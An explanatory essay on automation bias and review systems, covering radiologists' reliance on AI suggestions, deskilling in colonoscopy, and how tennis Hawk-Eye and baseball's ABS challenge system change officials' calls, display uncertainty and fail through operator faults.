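Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer despite evidence against it, in aviation. Much later, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a wrong answer comes first. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

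| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences do not directly measure the harm caused by wrong suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare the results with the same radiologists' performance without AI, so the 12 mammograms may also have been harder to rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the results do not carry over directly to practice.

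In a small study from July 2026, ten readers assessed 60 mammograms on their own and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. With the tool, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked.

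Missing marks were therefore more harmful than false ones. The marks carried suspicion scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them before. Both effects could differ in ordinary screening, where the AI would be wrong far less often. In this test, it gave misleading suggestions on 28 of the 60 scans.

The protection that experience offers also varies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

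People can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader came after either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold chosen for it.

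### Why accurate predictions did not help on average

People can misuse a machine's answer without copying it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from the X-ray alone, or from the X-ray plus an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the estimates with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

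The AI matched the specialists' opinion better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The AI's helpful and harmful effects on radiologists' accuracy cancelled out. Accuracy rose when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but fell when its prediction was uncertain. It also rose among radiologists who had been unsure and fell among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

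Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. In the model that best fitted the data, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own view 0.88. Combining the evidence correctly would mean removing the overlap and giving both a weight of 1.

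Suppose one patient in ten has a condition and a faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the probability from 10% to 25%. If the AI also reports 25% because of the same shadow, it adds no new information, and the radiologist should stay at 25%. A radiologist who keeps full confidence in the original view but also counts the AI's answer as new evidence, with a weight of 0.26, moves to 31%.

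If the AI has instead found something the radiologist missed, and that finding cuts the odds tenfold, the probability should fall from 25% to 3%. With a weight of 0.26, it falls only to 15%. The same person can therefore overreact to repeated evidence and underreact to new evidence.

This is why assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone could work better than having them share it. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its own answer was more accurate than that of a radiologist who had seen it. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists who hadn't seen its prediction did better than both the AI and radiologists who had. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

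The researchers calculated the best division of work for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

That division works around the radiologists' errors. Better training could make sharing the AI's answer worthwhile, because an ideal combination of both opinions would outperform 86% of radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. A separate human reading also helps partly because radiologists can use the clinical history, which this AI, based on a 2019 model, could not. A newer system that could read the history might leave fewer cases for people.

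Another option is to collect the person's and the machine's answers separately and combine them with a formula. *Beyond AI advice* reports that this increases accuracy. With enough past cases, the formula can account for how much the two answers overlap. However, Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may respond strategically. A radiologist who expects the formula to dilute a 70% estimate might report 95%.

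### When the machine's answer comes too late

Some information is useful only if the person has it early. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while the lack of a cough makes cancer more likely. A radiologist who learns about the cough only after reading the X-ray may have to read it again.

This is a good argument for showing the clinical history at the start, but a weaker one for showing the AI's answer. The history adds facts that the X-ray does not contain, while the AI in this experiment drew its conclusion from an image the radiologist already had. A mark on a tiny abnormality falls in between, because it gives the radiologist both a conclusion and a place to look. In the German screening study, the safety net displayed its mark only after the radiologist had judged the images normal.

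Recording a judgment first can also make people reluctant to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 participants who had initially disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after the analysis accounted for whether each answer was correct. If that ratio is the effect of one point on the study's five-point confidence scale, a person with a 60% chance of switching would have a 47% chance after becoming one point more confident. The researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, so the result needs confirmation.

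People who answer first sometimes move further toward the machine's answer than this. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast before seeing a recommendation, then gave a weight of 0.65 to a company AI's recommendation and 0.55 to a human expert's. Someone who had forecast 100 and then saw an AI recommendation of 140 would typically settle on 126. Whether the AI's weight is too high or too low depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person.

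### Hiding the answer or showing less of it

A rule that people must judge first works best if the software enforces it. In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI's risk score before reading the scan, and in PRAIM they could see its "normal" label. Software could hide every score, label and mark until the radiologist submits a reading. Tennis officials cannot see the machine's answer first, because they make their calls before Hawk-Eye displays a result.

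Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In another, explanations reduced over-reliance less than interventions that made people think more deliberately.

Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each AI output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were given probabilities, information about the AI's accuracy, and 50 example cases, but still combined the evidence badly. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

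*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hoong and Dreyfuss showing that less detailed AI risk scores can improve decisions. For chest X-rays, a clinic could display "very unlikely" when the AI is confident that a condition is absent and show nothing when it is uncertain. This would keep the predictions that helped radiologists most and hide many of those that misled them. But radiologists would soon learn that a blank screen meant the AI was unsure, and a single "very unlikely" category would treat probabilities of 1% and 15% alike.

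A clinic could test any of these changes by randomly assigning cases to the old or new display and counting both kinds of mistake. Suppose that hiding the AI's answer until after the first reading reduced over-reliance from 30 to 15 cases per 1,000 but increased incorrect self-reliance from 20 to 40. Total mistakes would rise from 50 to 55, but the change would still be worthwhile if a case of over-reliance did more than one and a third times as much harm as a case of incorrect self-reliance.

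## Who may ask for a review, and how first decisions change

Tennis line judges and baseball umpires make their calls before seeing the machine's result, so they can't copy it. But knowing that the result may publicly contradict their call a few seconds later can change how they decide. How often such contradictions happen depends on who can start a review.

### Every case, flagged cases or challenged cases

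Reviewing every case corrects the most mistakes, because nobody has to notice them first. This takes little extra work when the review is an automatic measurement, and ABS already tracks every pitch. When a review takes people's time, as arbitration does in breast screening, reviewing every case may not be worth that time.

A rule can instead let the machine select cases for review, as the German PRAIM study did with its safety net for mammograms that radiologists had called normal. The review didn't depend on the women suspecting a mistake, which they had little way of doing. But the machine can't flag a case if it makes the same mistake as the radiologist.

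Under a challenge system, the people affected by a decision choose whether to have it reviewed. This works best when they saw what happened. A catcher, for example, has a good view of the pitch and a reason to want a wrong call changed. Mistakes that nobody notices are not reviewed, and the system favours whichever side is better at noticing mistakes.

*The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025), a law journal article, argues that baseball should automate the call on every pitch. In an earlier trial, players challenged 2–3% of calls and won about half of their challenges. Another 5.5% of calls were wrong and went uncorrected, so challenges corrected only about 20% of umpires' mistakes.

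### The value of keeping a challenge

In MLB, only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and managers and coaches may not take part, according to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. Each team has two challenges and loses one each time a challenge fails, so players have to be selective. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* estimates that about half of all pitches in 2026 gave someone the right to challenge, but that only about 5% were reasonable to consider challenging.

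The site's formula weighs the same gain and loss as Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' rule for challenges, but it always values a lost challenge at 0.2 runs. Suppose a catcher is 50% sure that the umpire has wrongly called a ball, and correcting the call would be worth 0.1 runs. Half the time the challenge gains 0.1 runs, and half the time it costs 0.2, so on average the team loses 0.05 runs by challenging. If the correction were worth 0.3 runs, the team would gain 0.05 on average. The catcher should challenge when the chance of success is above

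0.2 / (0.2 + run value of the correction),

which is 67% for the first call and 40% for the second.

The fixed 0.2 is a simplification, because an unused challenge is worth nothing once the game ends. If a challenge is worth only 0.02 runs late in the ninth inning, the catcher needs a 17% chance of success to justify contesting the first call. Players seem to understand this. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers games up to mid-June, shows that players whose team still had both challenges won 60% of their challenges in the first inning and 36% in the ninth.

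### What a 54% overturn rate measures

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and ABS overturned 5,686 calls (54%), according to Blum. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49%, and pitchers, who rarely challenged, 40%.

As with cricket reviews, this rate doesn't show how often umpires are wrong, because players leave alone the many pitches that everyone can see were a ball or a strike. In 2025, umpires were right on 92.83% of calls and missed 10.9 per game, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. This implies about 152 calls per game. If umpires did about as well in 2026, a typical game looked like this:

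| | Calls per game | Wrong calls | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 4.4 | 2.3 | 54% |
| Not challenged | 148 | 8.6 | 6% |
| All | 152 | 10.9 | 7% |

Challenges would then have corrected about 21% of umpires' mistakes, close to the share in the earlier trial. The 2025 accuracy figure is only a rough guide to 2026, because the league also changed the official strike zone. UmpScorecards warns that its scores for the two years are not comparable, both because of that change and because it stopped giving umpires a margin of error. It still grades umpires on all their original calls, before any challenge.

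The overturn rate can be a misleading measure of an umpire's accuracy. In a game between the New York Yankees and the San Francisco Giants on 28 March, players challenged seven of umpire Chad Whitson's calls, and ABS overturned all of them. His overall accuracy that day was still 91.8%, about one percentage point below the 2025 average, according to a FanSided article that took the overturned calls as proof that ABS should judge every pitch.

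The overturn rate also depends on how willing players are to risk a challenge. Up to mid-June, players won 41% of their challenges with the bases loaded, when a correction can be worth a lot, and 55% with the bases empty. Umpires may have been equally accurate in both situations.

A player who challenges only when certain will rarely lose but will leave many wrong calls in place, so a high success rate does not make someone a good challenger. J.T. Realmuto of the Philadelphia Phillies won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers who made at least 75. William Contreras of the Milwaukee Brewers won only 57% of his 185, slightly below the average for catchers, but he prevented more runs with them than any other catcher.

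### Why most mistakes go unchallenged

Lee and colleagues looked at pitches that ABS would have ruled the other way by 1 to 3 inches, when the team hurt by the call still had a challenge left. Batters contested about 19% to 30% of these calls, depending on the distance, while pitchers and catchers contested about 31% to 65%.

Running out of challenges can't explain why many mistakes go uncorrected, and saving challenges for later explains little of it. Teams with one challenge left used it about as readily as teams with two, except when success already looked likely. Players' decisions followed the information they had at the time much more closely than the exact position of the pitch, which they couldn't see. Tennis players also very rarely use up their challenges, according to Almog and colleagues, yet many mistakes in tennis go uncorrected too. Giving players more challenges would therefore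 probably help less than one might expect.

### How Hawk-Eye changed tennis umpires' calls

To tell whether reviews change how umpires make their first calls, researchers need to know how umpires called before players could challenge them. Tennis is unusual in having this data, because Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could use it. Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's singles matches from that period with 589 played under the challenge system, all between 2005 and 2008.

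The records show where each ball landed and who won the point, but not what the umpires called. The researchers had to work out their mistakes from what happened next:

- If a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, someone had wrongly called it in.
- If a ball landed out and the players hit at least three more strokes, the officials had also let it pass as in.
- If every ball in a point landed in but the player who hit last lost the point, someone had wrongly called that ball out.
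- If a first serve landed in but the player served again, someone had wrongly called a fault.

For successful challenges, the researchers used separate challenge records to recover the call that Hawk-Eye had overturned. They checked how well their program linked challenges to points by using video of 43 matches with 144 challenges. The program linked 143 challenges to a point, 136 of them correctly.

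Umpires became more willing to call close balls in once players could challenge their calls. Before the challenge system, umpires made mistaken "in" calls on about a quarter of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. Under the system, that error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for factors such as ball speed and the score. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower.

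On its own, the 4.1-point fall could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 11.4 points to a rise of 4.0. The 8.6-point rise is borderline. Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence of a shift. The change in mistakes just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 25.9.

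### Why a wrong "out" call causes more trouble

When an umpire calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it out, the measurement overrides the call. The player who challenged normally wins the point, but on a first serve the ball counts as a fault and the server gets a second serve.

A wrong "out" call stops the rally. Hawk-Eye can show that the ball was in, but not how the rally would have ended. The chair umpire has to decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and then either awards the point or orders a replay. This decision comes just after a public correction, and a player can dispute it too. Umpires can avoid this situation by calling close balls in.

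Umpires' behaviour within matches fits the explanation. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, they became less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on later close balls. This effect was 8.9 percentage points larger for each overturned "out" call than for each overturned "in" call. A leading official from the time told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. However, umpires may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many close balls out, and the study can't separate this from a wish to avoid arguments.

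Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and nearly all the matches without challenges were played before the matches with them. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the 14.5-point difference shrank to 10.2 points and could have been due to chance.

### Did umpires stop trying?

Almog and colleagues found no sign overall that umpires concentrate less when they expect Hawk-Eye to correct their mistakes. On balls within 100 mm of the line, umpires' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, with a standard error of 0.8. The true change could be zero, but an increase of more than about half a percentage point is unlikely.

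Serves that landed within 20 mm of the line were the one exception to the average improvement. The error rate on these serves rose by 7.3 points from a base of 32%. Serves are the fastest shots, and this close to the line, paying more attention can do little to improve umpires' accuracy. A stronger tendency to call balls in can therefore cause more mistakes than it prevents. Between 20 and 100 mm from the line, umpires made fewer mistakes on both serves and other shots.

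### When review is worth less than it appears

A tournament deciding whether to buy Hawk-Eye could count its umpires' existing mistakes and estimate how many would be corrected by challenges. This estimate assumes that umpires will keep making the same mistakes. The following figures from Almog and colleagues are per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line. The last row applies that assumption.

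| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Made without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| Made with challenges | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Left uncorrected | 4.10 | 4.92 |
| Left uncorrected if umpires had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 |

The tournament would have expected 10.2 mistakes to remain, but only 9.0 did. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and corrections have no downside, the system is worth about 32% more than the tournament expected.

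But compared with that forecast, 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls remain. The system is therefore worth less than expected if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call.

Suppose Hawk-Eye costs $50,000 a week for one court, the upper end of the price reported in 2007, and officials make 625 close calls there. A mistaken "in" call costs the tournament $4,000 and a mistaken "out" call $400. If the tournament assumes umpires will make calls as they did before, it expects to save about $51,800 and buys the system. But umpires change how they make calls under review, so the tournament saves only about $46,000, which is less than it paid.

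Those losses are invented, and tennis has no obvious reason to value the two mistakes so differently, though medicine often does. If software contradicts radiologists only when they read a scan as normal, as PRAIM's safety net does, they have a reason to call more scans suspicious to avoid being corrected. A clinic that ignored this could underestimate how many healthy women it would recall.

The 32% figure is also less certain than it looks. It uses raw error rates and depends on a drop in umpires' overall mistakes that may be due to chance. It also leaves out the drawback of having to replay a point after an overturned "out" call.

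### Baseball umpires move towards the machine's zone

Baseball umpires shifted toward calling more balls and fewer strikes. Lee and colleagues used the trend from 2015 to 2025 to forecast the edges of the zone umpires would call in 2026, then compared the forecast with the umpires' actual calls. The called zone moved inward, closer to the ABS zone, by more than the trend predicted. The largest changes were at the bottom and on the side farther from the batter. The top edge stayed within the forecast.

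Umpires' strike zones had been getting sharper for years, meaning that calls changed more abruptly from ball to strike near an edge. The challenge system brought no clear improvement beyond that trend.

Umpires mainly became less likely to call a ball a strike. On four-seam fastballs just outside the ABS zone, they wrongly called strikes 25% of the time in 2026, down from an average of 42% between 2015 and 2025. The rate of wrongly called balls stayed at 15% for four-seam fastballs just inside the zone and rose from 13% to 18% for changeups, a slower pitch. Part of the improvement comes from measuring earlier calls against the ABS zone, which umpires were not trying to call before 2026.

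This comparison is not randomised, because every MLB umpire started working under the challenge system at the same time. The league also introduced its new definition of the zone that season. In early 2025, it had reduced the tolerance it allowed around the edge of the zone when grading umpires. FanGraphs reports that umpires then called more balls, became more accurate outside the zone and became less accurate inside it. A straight trend line through eleven seasons gives little weight to a change in the last one, so some of the change in 2026 may be a delayed effect of the new grading.

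MLB umpires still called the largest strike zone at three balls and no strikes and the smallest at no balls and two strikes. That habit disappeared in Korea, where the machine makes every call. MLB umpires did treat star players and others more alike in 2026, most clearly among batters.

### After an overturned call

If ABS changes a called ball to a strike at the bottom of the zone, the umpire learns that their called zone was too small there. Lee and colleagues checked whether umpires then called more strikes near that edge. They compared successful challenges with rejected ones, since both interrupt the game and draw attention to the umpire.

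After ABS turned a ball into a strike at one edge of the zone, umpires extended the zone at that edge for the rest of the game, and the other edges hardly moved. After ABS turned a strike into a ball, they seemed to pull the edge in, but this change could be due to chance. In the umpire's next game, before any new correction, the researchers detected neither adjustment, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

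Players choose which calls to challenge, so overturned and upheld calls may differ in other ways. Still, the results suggest that after an overturned call, umpires are more careful that evening but do not permanently change how they judge the edge of the strike zone. That may be reasonable, because one overturned call is weak evidence about an umpire's usual zone, particularly when players challenged it because it looked wrong.

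### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed without such software at four Polish centres that had introduced it in late 2021.

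In the three months before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without the software, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Doctors who get used to waiting for the software's marks may search less carefully when no marks appear. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without the software, so doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. With the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, one would expect the software to have made up for more of it. The study is a good reason to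 check for lost skill, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss is.

Colonoscopy software also helps during the examination, whereas Hawk-Eye and ABS are used after the call, so an umpire under a challenge system still practises on every pitch. This may be why the tennis study found no overall decline and why baseball umpires stayed as accurate as the trend predicted. Umpires are closer to the position of the Polish doctors when a machine makes the calls for them. Almog and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by the economist Sungwoo Cho on how umpires' skills decline after automated assistance.

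Comparing leagues doesn't settle how a challenge system affects umpires' first calls. In 2025, baseball's minor leagues used a challenge system but the major leagues did not. On pitches within a ball's width of the edge of the strike zone, minor league calls were right 81.6% of the time, even after challenges had corrected some, compared with 82.2% in the major leagues. But major league umpires are more experienced and would probably have been more accurate anyway.

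### What to monitor

An organisation that introduces reviews should keep the original call as well as the final one. Both the tennis and the baseball researchers had to reconstruct original calls because the main records contained only the corrected result. Without the original calls, nobody can tell whether a fall in final mistakes came from better first decisions or from more corrections.

A league should also count mistakes in each direction, before and after review, because total accuracy doesn't show that challenges help one side more than the other. For every 100 four-seam fastballs within 3 inches of the edge of the zone, Lee and colleagues' error rates imply about 12 wrongly called strikes, which hurt the batter, and 8 wrongly called balls, which hurt the pitcher. By mid-June, players had overturned 1,395 called balls but only 978 called strikes, according to Baseball Reference. Batters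 therefore suffered about 59% of these mistakes but got only 41% of the corrections. The fastball figures leave out pitches near the corners of the zone, but the other five pitch types show the same tendency.

Unchallenged mistakes are easy to count in baseball because ABS measures every pitch. Elsewhere, reviewers have to estimate the number by checking a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions, people appeal against 30, and 16 appeals succeed. If reviewers check 200 of the other 970 and find 10 mistakes, about 49 of the unchallenged decisions are probably wrong, and appeals have corrected about a quarter of all mistakes. The sample could also show whether some groups are less likely to appeal against a wrong decision.

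Doctors' performance without the machine needs its own test, because good results with it can hide a decline. A clinic could switch the software off on randomly chosen days and record what doctors find. It should start recording before the software arrives, for comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, it would need about 800 unaided examinations from before the software's arrival and about 800 from after. A small clinic would have to pool its results with others or accept that it could detect only a much larger loss.

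## Showing uncertainty and dealing with machine faults

Careful records can show months later how often a review system was wrong. But players and spectators have to decide immediately whether to believe it, usually from an animation of the ball.

### Why a calculated track looks like a recording

Cameras capture the ball only at intervals. At 120 frames a second, the rate Collins and Evans assumed for Hawk-Eye in cricket, a ball travelling at 80 mph moves about a foot (30 cm) between frames. The software fills in the gaps and draws one continuous path. For an lbw appeal, it extends that path from the pad to the stumps by predicting where the ball would have gone.

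The finished animation shows none of this uncertainty. The ball and the line both have crisp edges, so a gap of 1 mm looks as definite as a gap of 40 mm. Collins and Evans met university professors with strong technical skills who had not realised that Hawk-Eye's tennis "replays" were reconstructions subject to error. In a passage that Lippe and Kerschbaumer quote, Collins and Evans complain that the graphics look like a record of the real event but show only its most probable version.

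Ordinary video would let viewers check the animation against the footage. At the 2008 Australian Open, television showed only Hawk-Eye's animation of challenged balls, so viewers could not judge whether it looked right.

### Putting confidence on the screen

The sociologists Collins and Evans wanted every ruling to come with a confidence level. A broadcaster could draw a circle around the ball to mark the range of likely positions, or print a percentage beside it. Commentators could then say that Hawk-Eye gave only a 90% probability that the ball would have hit the stumps. Collins and Evans also wanted a "health warning" on every simulation, perhaps required by law, and suggested showing how many camera positions each track was based on. They cited as a model the Bank of England, which draws its inflation forecast as a fan that widens into the future.

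The percentage would have been about 60% for the Nadal shot that Hawk-Eye put 1 mm inside the baseline in the 2007 Wimbledon final, with either of the standard deviations estimated earlier (4.5 or 3.3 mm). Most challenges would have produced a percentage further from 50%. The vision researcher George Mather told Collins and Evans that, of the 1,380 challenges he had analysed, about 13% involved a ball within 5 mm of the line and about 25% a ball within 10 mm.

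Viewers can misread a circle drawn to show uncertainty. If the standard deviation is 4.5 mm and the ball is measured as 7 mm in, a circle that covers 95% of errors in each direction reaches 2 mm beyond the line. A viewer who sees the circle cross the line might think the call is a toss-up, although the chance that the ball was in is 94%. In The Conversation, Collins later suggested showing something like a spinning coin for very close balls. But a coin implies a 50% chance, and a ball measured as only 1 mm in already has about a 60% chance of being in.

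A percentage avoids both problems, but somebody must define it. When ABS shows a pitch a tenth of an inch inside the strike zone, the chance of a strike is 69% based on the reading alone and 65% after accounting for the umpire's call of "ball". Neither figure would mislead if it were labeled to show whether it includes the umpire's call. Both depend on knowing how the system's errors are distributed.

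### What baseball fans take from the animation

When a player challenges a pitch, MLB plays a video of about 10 seconds. It starts from the umpire's viewpoint, moves through several angles and ends with a close-up of the ball and the edge of the zone. If the pitch missed, a number shows by how much.

Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 fans about ABS. One called it "99% accurate" and another thought its margin of error "very slim", and both gave the animation as their reason. The first fan was impressed that the animation could show a single seam clipping the zone. The researchers found only two official comments on the system's error, one from 2021 and one from 2025, so the fans' confidence probably had little basis in published tests.

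99% is quite a good estimate of ABS's accuracy across all called pitches, since the error figures and umpire accuracy given earlier imply that it would misjudge about 1 in 100. But players challenge the close pitches, where the reading is far less certain, and a drawing of a seam touching the zone doesn't show that uncertainty.

Eleven interviews are too few to establish how common this impression is. The researchers found the fans through their own social networks and spoke to them before ABS reached the regular season. Showing some fans the standard animation and others a version with error bars would reveal whether the animation causes overconfidence, but nobody did this.

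### The case for a plain answer

Showing error bars could make a ruling harder to accept. A tennis player who loses a point on a ball labelled "60% in" has been told there is a 40% chance the call was wrong, and has no further appeal.

Collins and Evans understood this objection and illustrated it well. In cricket, a ball counts as hitting the wicket only if a bail falls. When a ball brushes the stumps and no bail falls, players put it down to luck and nobody calls the bails inaccurate. If a sport treated Hawk-Eye's output in the same way, its measurement error would no longer matter to the ruling. Hawk-Eye's inventor, Paul Hawkins, expects most sports to want this. Outside cricket, he said in CricTracker's *Hawk-Eye founder Paul Hawkins gives his verdict after Ben Stokes' call*, the answer would be "a definitive it's out or not out".

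Baseball fans also see a benefit in ABS. Arguments over balls and strikes used to end only when someone was ejected, but one fan told Wang and colleagues that ABS seems objective enough for both teams and the umpires to accept it as the final arbiter. They might be less willing to accept it if the stadium screen showed the system's certainty as a percentage.

Cricket is a counterexample, because its graphics show "umpire's call" to the whole ground and the ruling is still final. Cardiff University's *Bad call*, a page about a later book by Collins, Evans and Christopher Higgins, praises the sport for recognising that ball tracking has "a region of uncertainty". But viewers who read the label as an error bar are mistaken, because it covers near-certain hits and leaves out narrow misses.

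A league could show only "in" or "out" in the stadium and publish the measured distance and confidence level after the match. Players would get an answer they can act on, and anyone could count how many rulings were close to guesses.

### Faults that a margin cannot cover

A confidence level is based on a system's past errors under normal conditions, so it applies only when the system is working. It does not show that the cameras are following the wrong object, that an operator has switched the tracking off, or that the sound and picture are out of sync.

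Allowing for a few millimetres of measurement error does not help when an image is missing. In cricket's 2013 Ashes series, the third umpire gave England's Jonathan Trott out lbw while Hot Spot, a heat camera that can reveal contact between bat and ball, was unavailable because of "operator error", according to the University of Nottingham blogger adam (2013). Trott seemed convinced that he had hit the ball first.

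Protecting people from a fault takes somebody who can notice it, has the authority to hold the ruling, and can put things right afterwards. Three recent cases differ in all three respects.

### A strike confirmed 0.8 inch below the zone

In a game against the New York Yankees on 30 May 2026, the Athletics' Tyler Soderstrom challenged a called strike because he thought the pitch was low. The usual animation did not appear on the videoboard. After a short delay, umpire Adam Beck announced that ABS had confirmed the strike, and the Athletics lost a challenge. AP (2026) reports that the replay on MLB's website showed the pitch 0.8 inch below the zone.

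With a standard deviation of 0.2 inch, a tracking error of that size would occur about once in 30,000 readings. This case can be explained without one, because the published track had the pitch in the right category and the ruling that reached the field contradicted it. A fault is more likely when the machine and the umpire disagree by several inches, but checking only those cases would not have caught this fault, because the faulty message matched Beck's call.

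Soderstrom had noticed, but he had already used his only means of objecting. The missing animation was a warning sign for everyone in the stadium. Beck, who announced the result, was the last person who could have delayed it, but his only information came from the ABS controller through an earpiece. The Athletics saw the replay on a dugout iPad at the end of the inning. Their manager, Mark Kotsay, then spoke to the umpires but could not get the challenge back.

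Soderstrom eventually walked and his team won, so the harm was small. Returning the challenge would have been a simple remedy. The league could prevent a repeat by having the software withhold any ruling that does not match the track.

### The silent system at Wimbledon

In July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from a 5–4 lead in the first set against Britain's Sonay Kartal on Centre Court when a Kartal backhand landed long and the line-calling system didn't call it out. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that somebody had switched the system off on part of one side of the court, and that it missed three calls in one game.

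An electronic system that announces only "out" and "fault" is silent both when a ball is in and when the system is off. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, called the first two balls himself without knowing anything was wrong. On the third, Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and Helwerth halted the match to check whether the system was running.

Under the rules, the chair umpire makes the call when the system fails to, and the players replay the point only if the umpire cannot tell where the ball landed. Helwerth, the chair umpire, ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out, but Sally Bolton, chief executive of the All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, assumed he had not seen it properly.

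According to KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025), the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should both have told Helwerth that the system was down. A warning from either could have spared him the decision. The club apologised to the players and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand.

This stops one person's mistake from causing the same fault, but it does not help an umpire recognise a failure with another cause. For 2026, the club added "out" and "fault" signals to the scoreboards, according to AP's *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026). A blank scoreboard, like silence, could still mean either that the ball was in or that the system had failed. A light that stays on while the system is tracking would be more useful.

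Players can use the new video reviews to contest an umpire's judgment, such as whether a ball bounced twice, but not to challenge electronic line calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026).

### The wrong microphone in Adelaide

Australia's Alex Carey was on 72 in the third Ashes Test in December 2025 when England appealed for a catch behind the wicket. Umpire Ahsan Raza said not out, and England asked for a review. Snicko, which matches a sound trace to video, showed a large spike before the ball reached the bat. The third umpire, Chris Gaffaney, let the decision stand. Carey made 106 and said after play that he thought he had edged the ball.

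BBG Sports, which owns Snicko, accepted full responsibility for the error in a statement quoted in Sky Sports' *Snicko operator admits mistake led to incorrect Alex Carey not out decision*. The company concluded that the operator must have selected the wrong stump microphone. The sound came from the bowler's end of the pitch instead of the batter's, according to Wisden's *Alex Carey gets a reprieve from Snicko during his maiden Test century*.

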